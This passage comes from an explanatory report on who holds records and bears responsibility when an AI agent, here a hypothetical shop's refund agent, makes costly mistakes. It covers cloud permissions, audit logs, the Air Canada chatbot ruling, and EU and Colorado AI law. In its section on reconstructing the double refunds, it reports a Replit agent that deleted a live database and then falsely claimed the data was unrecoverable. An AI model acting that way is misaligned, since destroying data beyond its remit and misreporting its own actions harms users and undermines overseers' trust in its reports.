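The refund agent would reject these commands anyway if the shop set it up with signed user tokens, as AWS recommends for production, because the weakness affects only agents that accept AWS's own permissions as a login. But someone with the right to deploy new agents could still create one that uses the refund agent's role, so the shop would have to restrict that right too.

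An earlier AgentCore finding resembles Google's case more closely. AWS's starter toolkit deploys an agent and automatically creates a role for it. Unit 42 reported in November 2025 that this role's permissions extended across the customer's whole AWS account, so an intruder in one agent could read other agents' memories and download their container images. AWS replied that nobody should use these roles in a production system and added a warning to the documentation.

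AWS and its customers share the fault when an agent runs with an overly broad default role. AWS could have made the role narrower, and developers who get a working agent from a single command are likely to keep the role that came with it. But a company that read the warning and still used the role in production is solely at fault.

In all three cases, the shop could prevent most of the damage by writing its own role for the agent before the first deployment. The role would let the agent call the hosted model, save paused runs, write logs and reach its two tools. A thief with the agent's credentials could still request refunds, up to the refund service's limits, but could not open the shop's other storage or another agent's memory.

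## Who can explain and answer for what an agent did

An agent can make an expensive mistake without exceeding its permissions. Suppose the refund agent refunds 400 customers twice over one weekend. The duplicate refunds average $45 each and cost the shop $18,000. Stripe doesn't reject them because each order also contained other items, so the two refunds together don't exceed the original charge.

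On Monday the shop needs records it can use to explain what the agent did. It also needs a person with the authority to stop the agent, try to recover the money and prevent a repeat. A provider may hold the logs and a developer may be in charge of the agent, but neither fact determines who must legally bear the loss or answer a customer's complaint.

### Reconstructing the double refunds

Several faults could produce the same 400 pairs of payments. The connection may have failed after Stripe paid, and the agent may have retried with a new key instead of the saved one. The model may have requested each refund twice. Or the order system may have recorded refunds slowly, so when customers wrote again about their money, the agent found no refund on the order and issued another.

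Stripe's list of payments shows the pairs but not their cause. If both payments in a pair belong to the same run of the agent, the shop should look at the tool calls. One request from the model followed by two payment calls with different keys points to the retry code, while two requests point to the model or its instructions. If the payments belong to different runs, the shop needs to know what the order record contained when the agent read it the second time. The database won't show this on Monday because the order system will have updated the record by then.

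The model and prompt versions show whether the trouble began with a change to either. The identity record shows whether the refund agent or another program made the payment calls. For refunds above $50, the approval record shows whether a manager approved one payment or two.

The table shows who would hold each record. The managed columns are based on AWS's services, assuming the shop has switched on the optional logs.

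| Record | Framework the shop runs itself | Shop's framework code in a managed runtime | Agent defined and run on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | Shop | Shop; provider logs who called the agent and when | Shop; provider's trace |
| Model and prompt version | Shop | Shop for its code; provider for the settings of each deployed version | Provider, including any defaults the shop left in place |
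| Data the agent read | Shop | Shop | Provider's trace; shop for the original order |
| Tool calls | Shop | Provider for calls through its gateway; shop for the rest | Provider for the agent's steps; shop for its refund service |
| Agent's identity | Shop | Provider | Provider |
| Manager's approval | Shop | Shop | Shop |
| Payment | Stripe and shop | Stripe and shop | Stripe and shop |

One clear advantage of a platform's gateway log is that the agent cannot alter it. If a self-managed agent keeps its log inside its own container, an intruder who takes over the container can edit the log. The shop can avoid this by sending each entry immediately to separate storage, where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them.

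Nobody can recover a record that was never made, however the agent is managed. If the shop had never set up AWS's traces, it might see that refund calls doubled on Saturday without being able to tell why.

Running the agent again would not fill the gap, because a model can respond differently to the same complaint. The agent's explanation isn't reliable either. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a customer's live database and then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. A model's written reasoning can suggest where to look, but the shop should check it against the tool calls.

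Detailed logs also create a second copy of customers' names, addresses and complaints. The shop can reduce this duplication by logging the order number and the version of the order record, provided the order system keeps old versions.

### How many organisations can do this

Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security software, surveyed 2,800 security executives and practitioners in 10 countries for its *State of Cloud Security Report 2026*. Riley (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*, reports that 40% of organisations could not reconstruct an agent's actions. In financial services, the share was 46%.

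*40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the same 40% as organisations that "have been unable" to retrace those actions. That would include companies that failed once and companies that always fail, so the figure doesn't show how often investigations fail.

The two accounts also differ on who logs agents' activity under a developer's identity or access token. Riley reports that 53% of respondents said their organisation does this, while Pogorelec gives 53% as the share of engineers who do. Riley's version fits the sample better, since the respondents worked in security. If the refund agent had used a developer's token, the log would show that developer paying 400 customers twice.

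Withdrawing access is slow too. Riley reports that 60% of organisations need manual work to revoke access for non-human identities, and that revoking or replacing compromised developer credentials, keys and pipeline secrets takes 2.5 days on average. At ten double refunds an hour, a 2.5-day delay would add 600 double refunds, or $27,000. The shop could avoid most of that by stopping the agent's container, which doesn't require a new credential.

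Almost all respondents (97%) were nevertheless at least somewhat confident that they could secure their AI applications and the software these depend on, but only 36% could monitor AI behaviour in production. Organisations seem better at tracing code than at tracing agents. Lagonsin (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks flags AI agents cloud security risks*, reports that 75% could trace code from a developer's change to the running system, although Pogorelec puts the share that could do so for most of their production software at 33%. With such tracing, the shop could find out which version of the refund agent ran on Saturday, but not why it paid twice.

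The survey's findings on agents mainly concern software development, where 99% of organisations used them and 73% let them modify code, delivery settings or live systems. A coding agent on a developer's laptop often uses that developer's token, so the 53% may be much higher than the share for customer-service agents. The published findings also do not compare self-managed and managed agents, so they can't show which leave better records.

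### Naming an owner

If an alert about duplicate refunds arrives on Saturday, each of the shop's five developers may assume another will deal with it. The alert should therefore go to the owner named in the shop's register of agents, or to the owner's deputy.

The owner can be someone other than the person who wrote the code. The shop's head of customer service could own the refund agent, since that person already decides which complaints deserve a refund and could decide whether to ask 400 customers for money back. A developer would own the retry code and the logs. This fits CoSAI's principle that each component should have exactly one accountable party, as long as the shop writes down where each person's part ends. For example, a developer might be allowed to change the retry code without approval but need the owner's consent to raise a refund limit.

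A manager who approves a refund is not responsible for everything that follows. If the approval page showed one request for $60, the manager can answer for that payment but not for a duplicate the page never showed.

Unclear ownership also delays fixes. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 30% of organisations said that unclear rules for accepting risk stopped them from fixing problems before release. Pogorelec explains that without clear rules, known flaws can reach production before anyone has agreed who owns them or when a fix is due.

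Too much procedure can have a similar effect. AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations for its *Reimagine 2026* report, and found that some organisations still used reviews designed for six-month projects. In *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, Markovic (2026) reports that some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. Their agents are then unlikely to appear in any register, let alone have a named owner.

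AWS advises companies to keep people accountable for outcomes and to treat a new agent like an employee on probation, with a person approving its actions until it has proved reliable. Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, decides which controls a project needs by asking questions such as whether it uses personal data and whether a person must stay involved. A short list of such questions would suit the shop better than a committee. However, the interviews show what executives recommend, not whether the advice reduces mistakes.

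### A refund that Air Canada had to pay

Naming an employee as an agent's owner does not usually transfer the company's legal responsibility to that person. Companies have also had little success transferring it to the software, as a Canadian case about a refund shows.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

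Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was.

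The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether a fixed page or a chatbot supplied it. The decision did not depend on who operated the chatbot's servers. It does not bind other courts, and the chatbot was not an agent in the full sense because it could not issue refunds itself, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply at least as well to software that acts. If the refund agent wrongly told 400 customers that they would get their money back, their complaint would be against the shop, whether the agent ran in the shop's container or on AgentCore.

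### Duties under AI laws

Laws specific to AI add little to this for the shop because they focus on decisions with more serious consequences. They matter more to a company like the bank with forty agents, if one of those agents assesses loan applicants.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives separate duties to "providers" and "deployers" of AI systems. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The company that runs the servers is not necessarily the provider. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A bank that designs a loan agent for its own use would normally be both, even if it ran the agent on a managed platform.

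Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that handle ordinary retail refunds. If the shop served customers in the EU, it would mainly have to make sure they know they are dealing with AI and help its staff understand the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, softened the staff duty, so the shop would not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of knowledge.

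The bank would have many more duties for the loan agent. As provider, it would have to write technical documentation and build the agent to record events automatically. As deployer, it would have to monitor how the agent works and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act would require the bank, in both roles, to keep the automatic logs under its control, generally for at least six months. A bank that uses a managed platform should therefore check how long the platform keeps traces and whether the bank can export them.

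These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that national authorities received their enforcement powers in August 2026 as planned, though in practice enforcement can begin only in countries that have set up those authorities.

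An agent that the bank puts into use before December 2027 can also stay outside the high-risk rules until the bank significantly changes its design. Agents change often, so this exemption may not last long. Switching to a new model might count as a significant change, but a routine security fix probably would not.

The amended Act gives the bank one advantage if it uses a managed platform. Companies that supply tools, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider what information, technical access and other help they will give. This rule would cover a platform that runs the loan agent, but not LangGraph's maintainers, because it exempts tools and components that anyone can obtain under a free and open-source licence. A bank that manages its own LangGraph agent would have to study the code itself or pay for support.

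The same law limits the help available to a company that changes a product's purpose. If the bank buys a general customer-service agent and turns it into one that assesses loans, the bank becomes the system's provider, and the original vendor normally has to supply documentation and access for testing. But the vendor has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so the bank should check for such a clause before it starts.

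#### Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) assigns the roles differently. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. Retail refunds aren't on the list. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it.

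Under Colorado's law, a bank that builds a loan agent only for itself would be a "deployer" but not a "developer", because the law exempts tools built for internal use. The bank would have to tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it rejected someone, it would have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant could then ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to overturn the decision, and the bank would have to provide one as far as commercially reasonable. A reviewer who simply accepts the agent's output would not satisfy the law.

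For at least three years after each decision, the bank would also have to keep enough records to show that it complied. Depending on the case, these may include the tool's version numbers and a list of changes. Three years is much longer than the EU's minimum, but the EU rule covers the events a system logs automatically, while Colorado does not require the bank to keep every prompt and tool call.

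A vendor that sold the bank a finished loan agent would count as a developer under Colorado law. It would have to describe the agent's intended uses and known limitations, and give notice of material updates, which can include new default settings. Release notes would be enough only if the vendor also told each customer about them directly. The provider of a general agent platform would probably not have these duties, because the law covers makers of components only if they designed, marketed or configured them for tools like the loan agent. A change like AWS's new default model in November could therefore affect the bank's loan agent without the law requiring any notice.

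| Agent | Roles under the EU AI Act | Roles in Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's refund agent | Shop is provider and deployer, with light duties | Outside the law |
| Loan agent that the bank builds for itself, self-managed or on a platform | Bank is provider and deployer, with high-risk duties | Bank is deployer |
| Loan agent that the bank buys from a vendor | Vendor is provider; bank is deployer | Vendor is developer; bank is deployer |

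If a rejected applicant sues for discrimination under existing state law, Colorado divides the fault between developer and deployer according to what each did wrong. It also voids contract clauses that would make one pay damages for the other's discriminatory conduct. A developer can still rely on such a clause if it met its documentation duties and the deployer used the tool in a way the developer never intended. The new law gives individuals no additional right to sue, and the state's attorney general enforces the rest of it.

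#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers security flaws in software and places duties on those who sell a product rather than on those who use it. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and, from 11 December 2027, to meet most of its other requirements, including security updates. The shop does not sell its refund agent, so it is not a manufacturer.

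Open-source developers who make no money from their software are not manufacturers either. The Act sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that support free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but they don't face fines under the Act.

LangChain is harder to classify. It gives LangGraph away but sells hosting for LangGraph agents, and the Act's preamble treats earning money from related services through a software platform as a possible sign of commercial activity. If the authorities considered LangChain the manufacturer of LangGraph, it would have to handle flaws in the library regardless of any disclaimer in its licence. A service that customers use only over a network, such as AgentCore, generally falls outside the Act unless it forms part of a product. Other EU security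 rules do apply to large cloud companies.

None of this would help with the double refunds if the cause was the shop's own retry code.

### What the licence and the service terms promise

LangGraph's MIT licence provides the software "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the developers' liability for any claim or damages. If a fault in LangGraph had caused the double refunds, the shop would have little chance of recovering its $18,000 from the developers.

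A platform's terms don't offer much more compensation. AWS's 2025 standard customer agreement also provided services "as is" and excluded liability for lost revenue and profits. It generally limited a customer's claims to what it had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If the shop paid $200 a month for AgentCore, it could recover at most $2,400 under that limit, even if it proved that AWS had caused the double refunds.

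The agreement also made customers responsible for activity under their accounts, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. The refund agent acts under a role in the shop's account, so its payments would normally count as the shop's activity.

Paying customers get things that the licence does not offer, such as a support contract and bill credits when a service misses its promised availability. A large bank may negotiate a higher limit on damages, but a shop with five developers usually has to accept the standard terms. Insurance against mistaken payments would probably protect the shop better than the licence or the standard terms, if it can find a policy that covers payments made by software.

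### What moves to the provider

With a managed platform, the provider therefore does some of the work and is responsible for faults in its own systems, but it does not answer to the shop's customers for the agent's decisions. The platform improves accountability mainly through better records, which the shop has to switch on.

The difference is largest for small teams. Five developers with other priorities may never build a separate log store for a self-managed agent, so they would probably have more evidence about the double refunds if they had used a platform.

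Relying on the provider's records is awkward when the provider may be at fault. If AWS's gateway had sent each refund request twice, the shop would need AWS's logs to support a claim against AWS. The shop should therefore keep its own log in the refund service, which would show two requests for each order. It could then compare that log with Stripe's payment records without AWS's help.

The provider's records could also clear it. If there were one tool call in AWS's trace but two payments in the refund service's log, the fault would lie in the shop's code. Either result would be more useful to the shop than arguing about which company was in charge.

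Siddharth Deshpande of Palo Alto Networks told Lagonsin that businesses should be able to show that their controls work in practice, including that they can withdraw access quickly. The shop's owner could test this in an afternoon by picking a refund from last month, asking a developer who did not work on it to explain it from the records alone, and then timing how long it takes to stop a test copy of the agent.
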